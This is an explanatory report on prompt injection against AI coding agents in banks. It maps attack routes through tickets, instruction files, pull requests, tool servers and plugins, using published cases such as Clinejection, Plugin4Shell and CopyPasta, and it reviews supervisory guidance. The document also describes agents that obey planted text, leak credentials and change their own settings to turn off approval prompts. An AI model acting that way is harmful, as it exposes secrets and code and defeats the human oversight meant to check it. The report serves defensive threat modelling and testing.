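# Prompt filtering and adversarial testing for AI coding assistants in financial institutions

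## What a coding assistant reads and does, and why planted text can steer it

An AI coding assistant is software that uses a large language model, a system that generates text, to suggest, write or change program code. Some assistants only offer suggestions, while others, known as coding agents, also edit files, run commands and call other services. Financial firms now use both kinds, some across most of their engineering staff.

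A coding assistant reads far more text than its user types, including source files, bug reports, web pages and the output of other programs. Outsiders can write to several of these. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt filtering tries to stop it by checking the text that enters or leaves the assistant, then passing, altering, blocking or flagging that text. Adversarial testing means attacking the assistant, with the bank's permission, to find out what gets through. Both practices depend on knowing how someone else's text becomes part of the assistant's input.

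### Three kinds of assistant

Line completion is the oldest kind of coding assistant. While a developer types, the editor sends the surrounding code to a model and shows a likely continuation, which the developer accepts or ignores. The assistant cannot run anything, so a bad suggestion does harm only after the developer accepts it.

An agent in the code editor takes on a whole task. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two such products, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and describe how far they have moved beyond code completion. A developer can ask for a web application, and the agent plans the work, installs the software it needs, writes the code and tests it. To do that, it runs commands in the terminal, potentially with all the editor's privileges, which in practice are the developer's own. The developer can in principle refuse each command, but Liu and colleagues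 treat automatic execution as common practice because developers often ask for it to save time.

The third kind runs in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and releases code after a developer submits it. An event starts the agent, such as a new pull request (a proposed change awaiting review). The agent examines the change, posts comments and perhaps writes a correction, with nobody there to approve its steps. It uses the pipeline's credentials rather than a person's, and these may include the keys for publishing software.

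Many adoption figures have been published, but they measure different things. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, has been the most outspoken firm. On 25 August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, claimed AI wrote about a third of the company's code. By 4 September, his figure was about 40% of daily code, with a target above 50% by October, according to The Block's *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase’s daily code is AI-generated* (2025). Armstrong had made the tools compulsory and dismissed staff who did not comply, so he had a policy to defend. Neither report explains how Coinbase decides which lines count as AI-generated.

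In 2026, ITWeb's *Standard Bank transitions to AI-enabled organisation* reported that around a third of technology employees at Standard Bank, the South African group, use AI coding tools, and PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* reported that Deutsche Bank provides assistants to more than 15,000 developers. The clearest evidence of a move from suggestions to agents comes from Sberbank in Russia. In CNews' *От ассистентов к агентам* (2026), the bank claims that the number of its developers who use agent mode daily grew almost fivefold in three months, while their use of chat and inline suggestions fell by 67%. Its engineers now start 95 agent tasks for every five ordinary chat requests. These are the bank's own numbers, and Sberbank also distributes its own assistant, GigaCode, so some caution about the size of the change is warranted, though the direction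 seems believable.

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs limited Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's tools to engineers, after letting bankers and traders use them for months. NDTV's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, gives productivity and risk as the reasons and puts the number of engineers at 12,000. The restriction removes the least experienced users, but the engineers who keep access probably have the accounts that reach the most source code and systems.

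### One request at the example bank

The example bank is invented. It has 2,000 developers, each with an agent in the code editor. Another agent reviews pull requests in the build pipeline. One of the bank's repositories (stores of source code and its history) holds the payments software.

A developer on the payments team picks up a ticket about transfers that fail in the overnight run when their reference field is empty. She asks her agent to fix the fault and add a test, and the agent works on the task in a loop.

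1. The editor's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one step. It contains the supplier's standing instructions, a list of the tools the agent may use, the repository's instruction file (a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that holds standing guidance for agents), the developer's request and perhaps the file she has open.
2. The model continues this text. Its continuation proposes an action, here to fetch the ticket. So far nothing has happened outside the model. It has only produced some words in an agreed format that name a tool and the details the tool needs.
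3. The software around the model recognises the format, compares the proposal with its permission settings, asks the developer for approval if the settings require that, and runs the tool.
4. The result returns to the context. In this case it is the full ticket, including every comment that anyone has added. The software sends the enlarged context to the model, and the loop goes back to the second step.

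The agent then opens the source file, searches for related functions, edits a line, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message and proposes no further action. Even a small repair can take a dozen turns or more. The software typically sends the whole context again at each turn, so agents process a lot of text. This may help explain why Sberbank's use of models for code grew thirtyfold in five months, to 1.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). By the last turn, the developer's request is a tiny part of what the model has received, and nearly all the rest came from files, tickets and tools.

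Now suppose the ticket began as an email from a merchant, which the bank's support system copied in full. Someone outside the bank has added a paragraph to the email telling any coding agent that processes the ticket to collect configuration values and send them elsewhere. The developer read only the first lines of the ticket. At the fourth step, the paragraph enters the context along with the genuine bug report, and at the next step the model may propose an action that serves the outsider. If it does, the surrounding software runs the action, because the proposal is well formed and the agent has permission to use the tool. The attacker needs no malware, stolen password or access to the bank's network.

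The reviewing agent in the pipeline goes through the same loop, but nobody approves the third step. It is also more exposed, because whoever submits a change writes the code, comments and description that make up most of what the agent reads. Line completion stops after the second step. Planted text can still influence its suggestions, but they have no effect until a person accepts them.

Liu and colleagues define the attack in nearly these terms. A developer gives the agent an instruction for a codebase, and the work draws on external resources such as copied repositories, shared rule files (instruction files that developers download and reuse) and tool servers. A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra tools or data, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The attacker can alter only these external resources, and the attack succeeds if the agent runs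 an unauthorised command while carrying out the developer's instruction. In tests of Copilot and Cursor with 2025 models, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%, assuming the developer had switched on automatic execution. That assumption matters a good deal because automatic execution removes the only point at which a person could have refused the command.

### Why the model has no boundary between instructions and data

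Security staff new to this problem often compare it with SQL injection, an old and well-understood flaw in web applications. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a web page asks for a customer's name and the application pastes the answer straight into a query, an attacker can type a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database will execute it as an instruction rather than treat it as data.

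Parameterised queries cure that flaw. The application sends the database a query with a gap where the customer's name belongs, and supplies the name separately. The instruction is already fixed when the name arrives, so the database treats whatever the attacker types only as a name.

A language model has no such gap to fill. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). He warns that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar cure. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The supplier's instructions, the developer's request and the merchant's email all become one sequence of tokens, and the model computes a likely continuation of the whole sequence.

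Suppliers use markers to show models where the user's text and tool results begin, and train them to tend to favour the user's text. David C lists this kind of training among the current lines of research, along with marking data more visibly and detecting injections before they reach the model. He objects that each of these adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain. Good training makes a model ignore the paragraph in the ticket more often, but a bank cannot rely on that tendency as it can rely on the database, which ignores the attacker's SQL every time because of how it works.

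David C argues from the way current models operate and reports no experiment. He concludes only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and a different model design might change that. His claim also concerns the model alone. In the loop above, ordinary software carries out the third step, and it can enforce a fixed rule, for instance that the agent may never contact an address outside the bank. David C recommends putting most of the design effort into safeguards of this kind, which limit what the system can do even if malicious text has reached the model.

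David C describes the underlying weakness with an older term, "confused deputy", which means a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. The merchant's correspondent cannot read the bank's configuration files, but the planted paragraph gets the developer's agent to read them for him. Engineers can usually repair a classical confused deputy. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for one.

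### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term prompt injection dates from 2022, when the attacker was normally the user. In these attacks, called direct injection, people typed instructions into a chatbot to pull it away from its assigned task or to make it reveal its developer's hidden instructions.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). In this attack, someone with no access to the assistant places instructions where it is likely to pick them up. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Text on a web page, invisible to the human visitor, could take effect once the chatbot's sidebar had loaded the page. They also tried the attack on code-completion engines and noted that an attacker could plant prompts in code that developers import from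 public repositories. They argued that once a model retrieves outside material, processing untrusted text comes close to executing untrusted code.

The examples from 2023 look mild now, mainly because assistants could do so little then. A completion engine could at worst suggest a bad line of code. Greshake and colleagues foresaw that the risk would grow with autonomy, and the agents that Liu and colleagues tested already had access to a terminal.

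One route on their list falls between direct and indirect injection because the user enters text that an attacker wrote. The user copies a snippet from the attacker's website, hidden instructions included, and pastes it into the assistant. Developers paste error messages and code fragments all day, so a bank that inspects only files and tool results, and trusts everything in the user's part of the context, would leave this route open.

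Jailbreaking, by contrast, means getting a model to drop the restrictions its supplier has trained into it, typically by setting up a fictional scenario or a pretended "developer mode" in which no rules apply. The person doing it is usually the user, who wants something the model would otherwise refuse. The terms are not settled, and Greshake and colleagues count attempts to get round content restrictions as prompt injection. The two can also occur together, as when planted text uses a jailbreaking trick to get past a refusal. The difference still matters to a bank, because a filter that a supplier has tuned to catch jailbreaks may let a politely worded injection pass. The paragraph in the merchant's email asked for nothing offensive. The problem was who had asked, since reading configuration files and sending web requests are normal parts of a developer's work.

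### What a bank stands to lose

David C suggests estimating the damage by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. At the example bank, the attacker could start by stealing secrets, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to systems. Developers' machines and repositories tend to contain some in configuration files and terminal settings. Liu and colleagues used a plainly worded line in a rule file to make Cursor search a codebase for keys and try to send them to an outside server. Until the bank notices the theft and replaces a stolen key, the attacker can use it to enter any system it opens, without further help from the agent.

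A leak of proprietary code is harder to recover from. A bank's repositories hold its pricing models and fraud-detection rules, and a criminal who knows those rules can design transactions that avoid triggering them. Customer data is at risk wherever a developer's account can access it, which may include test databases that contain real records and log files used for debugging.

The payments repository also poses a different risk, because an attacker may prefer to change the code there rather than steal data. An agent that writes code can introduce a vulnerability, and if the change passes review, the build pipeline will deliver it to the systems that move customers' money, where it stays after the agent's session has ended. According to PYMNTS, Deutsche Bank deals with faulty code in general by holding developers responsible for whatever they commit. That gives developers a strong reason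 to read the agent's changes closely, but it does not cover the commands an agent runs before there is anything to commit. In the case of the merchant's email, the configuration values would have left the bank at that stage.

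## Mapping the routes by which an attacker can reach the assistant

The merchant's email reached a developer's agent because the bank's support system had copied it into a ticket. The people who run that system probably never thought of it as a way into a developer's laptop. A route map records such connections before an attacker finds them. Its author takes each piece of text the assistant reads and traces it back to the people who can write it, then forward to the systems and secrets the assistant could expose.

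### Four questions for each agent

The bank needs a separate map for each agent, because the agent in the code editor and the agent in the build pipeline read different inputs and have different credentials. The security team answers four questions for each agent.

1. What does the agent read? The full context of a few real sessions is a better starting point than the supplier's product page. It includes text that nobody deliberately supplied, such as instruction files that load automatically, the descriptions that come with each tool, and library files the agent opened while searching for a function.
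2. Who can write to each source? The team has to follow the text to its real author. A support employee owns the merchant's ticket, but the merchant wrote it.
3. Which tools and secrets are within reach? This covers anything the agent's account can open, including passwords saved in other programs' settings and storage that the agent shares with other automated jobs.
4. Where can data leave? Any place counts if the agent can write to it and an outsider can read it. Approved services belong on the list too, since a comment on a public page can carry a stolen key just as well as a connection to an unknown server.

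The table gives the answers for the example bank, assuming that the editor agent has internet access and the developer's permissions, and that the payments repository is private.

| What the agent reads | Who can write to it | Tools and secrets within reach | Where data can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets (editor agent) | Anyone who emails the support address | Terminal, source code, keys on the laptop | Web requests, ticket comments, commits |
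| Error reports and firewall logs, through tool servers (editor agent) | Anyone who can send a request to the bank's website or app | The same, plus the tool servers' own keys | Web requests, calls to other tool servers |
| Instruction files (both agents) | Anyone whose change the bank merges; authors of copied repositories; websites that save files to a laptop | Whatever the agent can open, plus its own settings | Web requests, or a changed address for the model service |
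| Plugins (editor agent) | The publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's repository | Everything the developer can open, in every session | Any connection the laptop allows |
| Pull requests (review agent) | Staff, contractors, authors of library release notes | Pipeline credentials, build cache, perhaps release keys | Review comments, build logs, commits |
| Library code, web pages, suppliers' documentation (both agents) | Library maintainers, site owners, anyone who hijacks their accounts | Whatever the agent can open | As for the agent concerned |

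A bank is most likely to make a mistake in the row for pull requests. Automated tools that propose library updates often copy the library's release notes, which people outside the bank wrote, into the pull request's description. The team might miss this and list only employees and contractors as authors, because outsiders cannot open a pull request on a private repository.

The last row is easy to leave out because developers think of documentation and library code as reference material. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes the researcher Alon Hertz, who says that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth" and that the people supervising them do the same. In a demonstration described in its *Exploit Brief*, the AI Now Institute scattered instructions across a library's source code and got Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex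 to run its commands while they were checking the library for security problems. The attack needed no instruction file, plugin or tool server. A bank that uses an agent to vet outside libraries therefore opens this route by deliberately giving the agent untrusted code to read.

### Checking the map for gaps

A published taxonomy can help the team find sources it has missed. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) classifies attacks by how the injected text arrives, what form it takes and what happens afterwards.

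Malicious input can reach the assistant directly from the user, indirectly through repositories, documentation and web pages, or through the protocol that connects an agent to its tools. It may be ordinary language, sometimes encoded to get past a filter, an image, or program code altered to change what the assistant suggests without changing what the code does. Some attacks end after one action, some persist because they alter settings or stored memory, and some spread to other repositories or agents.

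The merchant's email is an indirect attack in ordinary language that ends after one action. The attack would persist if the paragraph in the email got the agent to change its own settings. The review includes a real flaw of this type, in which planted text could make GitHub Copilot edit a settings file to turn off its own approval prompts, so that later commands ran without anyone's consent. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025.

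Maloyan and Namiot also rank attackers by what they can do. Attackers at the lowest level can post issues, comments, documentation or web pages. Those at the next level can also publish tool servers and extensions, and those at the highest can intercept network traffic. Even attackers at the lowest level can write to several of the channels listed in the bank's table.

The review synthesises 78 earlier studies, and Maloyan and Namiot say they did not repeat any of the experiments. Its abstract counts 42 attack techniques but its list of contributions counts 31, so the categories are more useful to a bank than the total. The review rates Claude Code's overall vulnerability as low and Cursor's as critical, based largely on features such as mandatory confirmation. A bank should map attack routes just as thoroughly for a product with a good rating, since several of the attacks below worked against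 Claude Code.

### Instruction files

An agent is designed to follow instruction files, so anyone who can put one in a folder where the agent works can give it instructions.

Forever Security, whose software monitors coding agents, found a planted AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but was meant to make Codex install a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Forever's software stopped the attempt, and nobody knows how the file got there.

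The company's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then looked at how such a file could arrive. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program, but not for a plain text file. Codex ignores an AGENTS.md file in folders it does not trust, but Downloads is already trusted if the user has worked there before.

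When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, inside an isolated virtual machine. The file's length and dull tone seemed to matter, because Codex refused a short request to install the same package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in every later Codex session, in any project.

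Claude Code was harder to fool, but a different attack worked. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file that asked for a small settings change, supposedly to use the company's internal gateway. The change actually sent Claude Code's requests and the user's login token to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. With a captured token, the researchers took over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code within the same session.

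The two rates measure different attacks, so they are weak evidence about which product is safer. They do show that an attacker can use this route to compromise an account as well as a laptop at a bank. Help Net Security reports no reply from either supplier, and the researchers say "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as designed. They advise users never to start an agent in Downloads and to read any instruction file written by someone else, including those in copied repositories, before an agent reads it. According to Forever's own data, about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads.

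NVIDIA's red team found another way to deliver an AGENTS.md file to Codex, through a malicious library that the project depends on. The attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, so the file doesn't provide initial access. However, a bank could remove the library and assume the incident is over while the file is still there.

### Issues and pull requests

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up another agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) filed in Cline's GitHub repository. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the flaw this created. The agent started whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue. The issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions, and the agent had permission to run commands.

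The maintainers had not given this job the credentials for publishing Cline, so someone mapping its access hastily would have found little of value within reach. However, the job shared a build cache, which stores files from earlier runs to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases (Willison, 2026). Someone who controlled the first job could leave altered files in the cache for the second, which did hold publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish the ordinary releases that most users install. The third mapping question therefore has to cover shared storage.

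Khan tested the entry point in a copy of the repository with his own account, and the model followed the planted title every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February after getting no substantive reply. Cline removed the agent the same day and stopped using the cache in release jobs. On 11 February it told Khan that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, but it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February an unknown person used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and Cline admitted its mistake with the token only after the release had appeared.

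The unauthorised release was a real attack, but how it began is less certain. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he could not prove that the intruder used it. He found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything. Aikido Security had already publicly described the same misconfiguration under the name PromptPwnd, so others knew to look for it.

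In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed that the problem extended beyond one careless project. Their attack, which Guan named Comment and Control, targeted three agents that run on GitHub's automation service. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that planted titles and comments led all three to reveal credentials. Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, while Copilot required a person to assign it the issue, but the instructions for Copilot were in text that GitHub does not display.

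Stolen data left through GitHub, in a comment, a log or a commit. Copilot had three extra protections: it hid sensitive settings from the commands it ran, scanned its changes for secrets and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three. The network restriction failed because it permitted connections to GitHub, which the agent needed to submit its work. At the example bank, data could leave the same way through the review agent's comments and logs, although an outsider would need some way to read them.

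The suppliers accepted that the attacks worked but disagreed about how serious they were. Guan's post, preserved in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), gives their replies. Anthropic rated the flaw critical but said its review tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the one command Guan had used and paid him $100. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's standing instructions. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue with no significant security risk. After Guan sent more evidence, it called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and paid $500.

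Guan regards the first two fixes as narrow because the agents kept the same broad tools, though he did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's change. He also notes that, by default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from a copy of the repository. The attack therefore works only against a project that has relaxed that rule or an agent that starts from issues and comments.

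Novee, a security company, presented similar findings in August 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Novee's researchers found critical flaws in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories under the suppliers' default settings, and that an outsider could exploit them with a single issue. This weakens the assumption that a bank is safe because it copied the supplier's example configuration.

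The cases from Guan and Novee are demonstrations, but attackers have also targeted build pipelines, most visibly in early 2026, when an account named hackerbot-claw attacked well-known repositories. Pillar Security reports that the affected projects have repaired the damage but that thousands of other repositories still have the same misconfigurations.

### Tool servers

A tool server can bring an attacker's text into the context through its tool descriptions, which the agent reads to learn what each tool does. Maloyan and Namiot recount a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a tool's description contained instructions for the agent to collect a credentials file first and pass it along with an ordinary request. They also list servers whose behaviour the publisher changes after a customer has approved them. A bank can reduce these risks by choosing its servers carefully and requiring approval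 for each new version.

Choosing tool servers carefully does not prevent attacks that arrive in the data a trustworthy server delivers. Sentry, for example, collects error reports from running software, and the key for submitting them is public. Hyrax (2026) describes an attack called AgentJacking, which Tenet Security published in June 2026. Tenet's researchers sent Sentry a fake error report containing instructions. When a coding agent fetched the report through a tool server, the agent ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine. Tenet reported success in 85% of attempts across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

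Firewall logs can carry text in the same way. In a demonstration called GhostJacking, a firewall blocked a malicious request and logged its exact text, as normal. An agent later reviewed the blocked traffic and executed what it found there. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code in a vendor-recommended configuration. Companies that sell security products publicized both rates, so a bank should test its own set-up before relying on them. The entry point is plausible whatever the exact rate, because anyone on the internet can cause an error or trigger a firewall rule.

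Conventional software flaws also open the route. OX Security's research on MCP led to ten CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A bank can check the versions it runs against such entries and install the fixes, but it cannot patch against a fake error report, because every component involved is working correctly.

Attackers can also add a tool server without the developer's knowledge. Hyrax describes SymJack, a technique that Adversa AI disclosed in May 2026. It uses a disguised link inside a repository to turn a harmless-looking file copy into a change to the agent's list of tool servers. The developer approves the copy, and later sessions load the attacker's server. The map should therefore include the file that lists the servers as well as the servers themselves.

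### Plugins

Developers install plugins from online marketplaces to add abilities to an agent. To stop a publisher from swapping in malicious code after a review, a marketplace ties each plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact version of the code. This is called pinning.

In September 2026 Air Security published a flaw in pinning called Plugin4Shell. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the reviewed version but never checked which version they had received. Git, which stores the code, allows a branch name to look like a commit hash, and it can use the branch instead of the commit when the two clash. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported a correct installation. Google's Gemini CLI had a slightly different fault with the same result. The fix is a single check after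 the download that the version matches the pin.

The attack requires no action from the developer. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the new code can reach people who installed a reviewed plugin months earlier. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) says that Air Security built working demonstrations against Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI and reported no use of the flaw by attackers.

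Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and will not repair it. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when the research came out. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, disputed the exposure because its platform forbids branch names that imitate commit hashes. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's restriction protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but not those a bank keeps on its own Git server, because self-hosted servers allow such names.

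Air Security stands to gain if the flaw appears serious, because it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. It bases its claim that attackers could realistically gain control of a plugin on its other work. In one test, a plugin it had built spread to more than 26,000 agents before being removed. In another study, it reported that 925 skills, which are packaged instructions for agents, were no longer controlled by their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents.

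Chandran and Kavitha, writing for the security company CyberProof, describe a real incident in which a legitimate, digitally signed coding agent delivered and ran a credential-stealing attack. A bank that approves software by checking its signature would have let the agent through, because the danger came from what someone had added to it.

### Text that copies itself

In September 2025 the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated CopyPasta, a proof-of-concept prompt injection that spreads from one repository to another. The planted text is disguised as a software licence and contains an instruction that the agent must include the licence in the files it works on. An agent that complies still does its assigned task, but it also copies the injection into those files, where another developer's agent can read it, perhaps in a different project. The attack needs no malware because the agents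 do the copying, and a reviewer may skim past a licence notice.

Vaughan (2026) describes a related threat, the Miasma worm, which attackers released in June 2026. It planted credential-stealing code in repositories, including some of Microsoft's, and set the code to run as soon as a developer opened the repository in a coding agent. The worm targeted fifteen tools, and on 9 June its full source code appeared on GitHub, where anyone could copy it.

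Unlike CopyPasta, Miasma relied largely on hooks, which are commands in a configuration file that the agent's software runs automatically at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. A hook runs without any decision by the model, so a filter that checks the model's context for persuasive instructions would miss it. The example bank should therefore include agents' configuration files on its map alongside instruction files, even though configuration files contain settings rather than prose.

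### Ranking the bank's routes

Maloyan and Namiot cite Meta's "Rule of Two", which is a quick first test. An agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted text, it can reach sensitive data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The editor agent has all three whenever it opens a merchant's ticket. Many rows of the table would fail this test, so the bank also has to consider how easily an outsider can write to the source, whether a person sees the action before it happens, how far the damage could spread, and whether attackers already use the route. On those grounds, a reasonable order for the example bank is as follows.

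1. Support tickets, error reports and firewall logs come first. Anyone on the internet can write to them, and agents read them on machines that hold source code and keys.
2. Pull requests come second. Few outsiders can influence them in a private repository, but nobody approves the review agent's steps, and its credentials may lead to the software that moves customers' money.
3. Instruction and configuration files come third. Attackers have already used both, and a changed setting can outlast the session. The bank's own merge reviews cover the files in its repositories, so most of the exposure comes from copied projects and downloads.
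4. Plugins come fourth. One bad update could reach a large share of the 2,000 developers at once, but the bank can allow a short list of plugins and insist on patched agents.
5. Library code, web pages and documentation come last, mainly because an attacker has to guess which of them the bank's agents will read.

Text that copies itself is not listed separately because it can enter by any of these routes. It makes any agent that can write to several repositories more important.

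This order is a judgement, and small changes at the bank could alter it. If the bank ran an agent on a public repository, issues and pull requests would move to the top, because strangers could write to them and the agent would start without approval, as at Cline. The order may also depend on the developer's request. *The Silent Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises an August 2026 paper that found that the task a user sets affects the risk from a poisoned repository more than the planted text does. If that finding holds up, a bank should record the usual tasks beside each source, because a repository that is fairly safe for one request may be dangerous for another.

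## Establishing what financial supervisors require

The example bank ranked its attack routes by its own judgement, and a supervisor may want to know how it chose that order. Hardly any supervisory document mentions coding assistants, so the bank has to work out which of the general ones apply. It can sort them by the consequences of ignoring them. A supervisor can enforce a binding rule with orders and fines. Guidance describes what the supervisor will look for, and a bank that departs from it should expect questions. A voluntary framework has no force until the bank adopts it, after which internal auditors will measure the bank against it.

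Binding rules usually apply to coding assistants without naming them, because they cover all of a bank's software and suppliers. The official texts that name prompt injection are mostly guidance or general warnings. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) reports that the G7 Cyber Expert Group warned finance ministers in September 2025 that attackers could use prompt injection to manipulate outputs or retrieve sensitive information. *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, suggests that institutions include prompt injection in their threat modelling and adversarial testing, though only as a measure they "can consider". A bank therefore has to rely on older technology rules for the duty itself and use the newer guidance to decide what that duty requires for a coding assistant.

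### American model guidance excludes coding assistants

For fifteen years, American banks managed their models under supervisory guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, which supervises national banks) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2 (American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving".

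The guidance would have fitted a coding assistant badly anyway, because the agencies define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as a credit score, and an assistant produces text. The OCC also states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it.

The exclusion covers the assistant but not the software it helps to write. If a developer has an agent rewrite part of a credit-scoring model, the model stays within the guidance, and the bank's validation team should test it as usual. The agencies also recognised that a bank's existing risk management and governance should inform its controls on generative AI, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). For a national bank, that existing framework includes binding federal information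 security standards, which require it to restrict access to customer information, test its main controls regularly and oversee its service providers. These standards apply to a coding agent if its account can open customer records.

In its April bulletin, the OCC also said that the three agencies would soon publish a request for information about AI in banking, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments and creates no duties. In May, Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) described the request as still to come. Steptoe's summary of the regulatory background, dated 16 November, covers the April guidance but does not mention a request, which suggests that the agencies had still not issued it.

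The FDIC has published a different request that is easy to mistake for the promised one. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that this request concerns the agency's examinations of banks' IT and mentions agentic AI. The FDIC also asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a technology from controlled experimentation, which matters to any bank running a trial of coding agents.

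### What examiners asked in June and October 2026

Examiners began questioning banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. On 12 June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Examiners also asked how banks oversee AI vendors and their subcontractors, how they protect client data, and whether they have "kill switches". A central concern was AI that exceeds its intended tasks or access, including tools that infer data beyond their authorised limits. The sources did not name software development among the higher-risk areas.

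Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that by October the three federal agencies had begun asking what limits banks place on agents, how they approve and monitor the agents' actions, whether they can audit the agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down. Examiners also asked about models developed in China. A bank may be using one without having decided to, since some coding assistants let developers choose among several suppliers' models.

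The October questions are mainly about agents used in cyber defence. Applying them to coding agents is a small extrapolation, because a coding agent can also act on a bank's systems and hold its credentials. According to both stories, the regulators are gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do.

The example bank could answer many of these questions from its route map, which records what each agent can reach, but the questions about shutdown would be harder. A developer can stop one session by closing the editor, but if an attack spread through a shared instruction file, the security team would need to stop the agents of all 2,000 developers at once, along with the review agent in the pipeline.

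### The OCC's framework for its examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a written framework for generative and agentic AI. The covering bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), takes its title from the federal government's new term for AI, which the OCC adopted after an executive order. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to treat AI as something that can add to existing risks, such as operational and compliance risk, rather than as a separate category.

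The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework's language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says examiners may still refer to it in upcoming examinations.

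The framework starts with a written purpose for each system. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests stating an agent's limits in terms the bank can test. "Improves code quality" is too vague to test. The example bank could instead write that its review agent reads pull requests in named repositories, posts comments, never changes files and never contacts an outside address. A tester can then try to make the agent break each limit. The OCC adds that an action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result appears reasonable. If planted text led the agent to open a configuration file it did not need, that could therefore count as a control failure even if no data left the bank.

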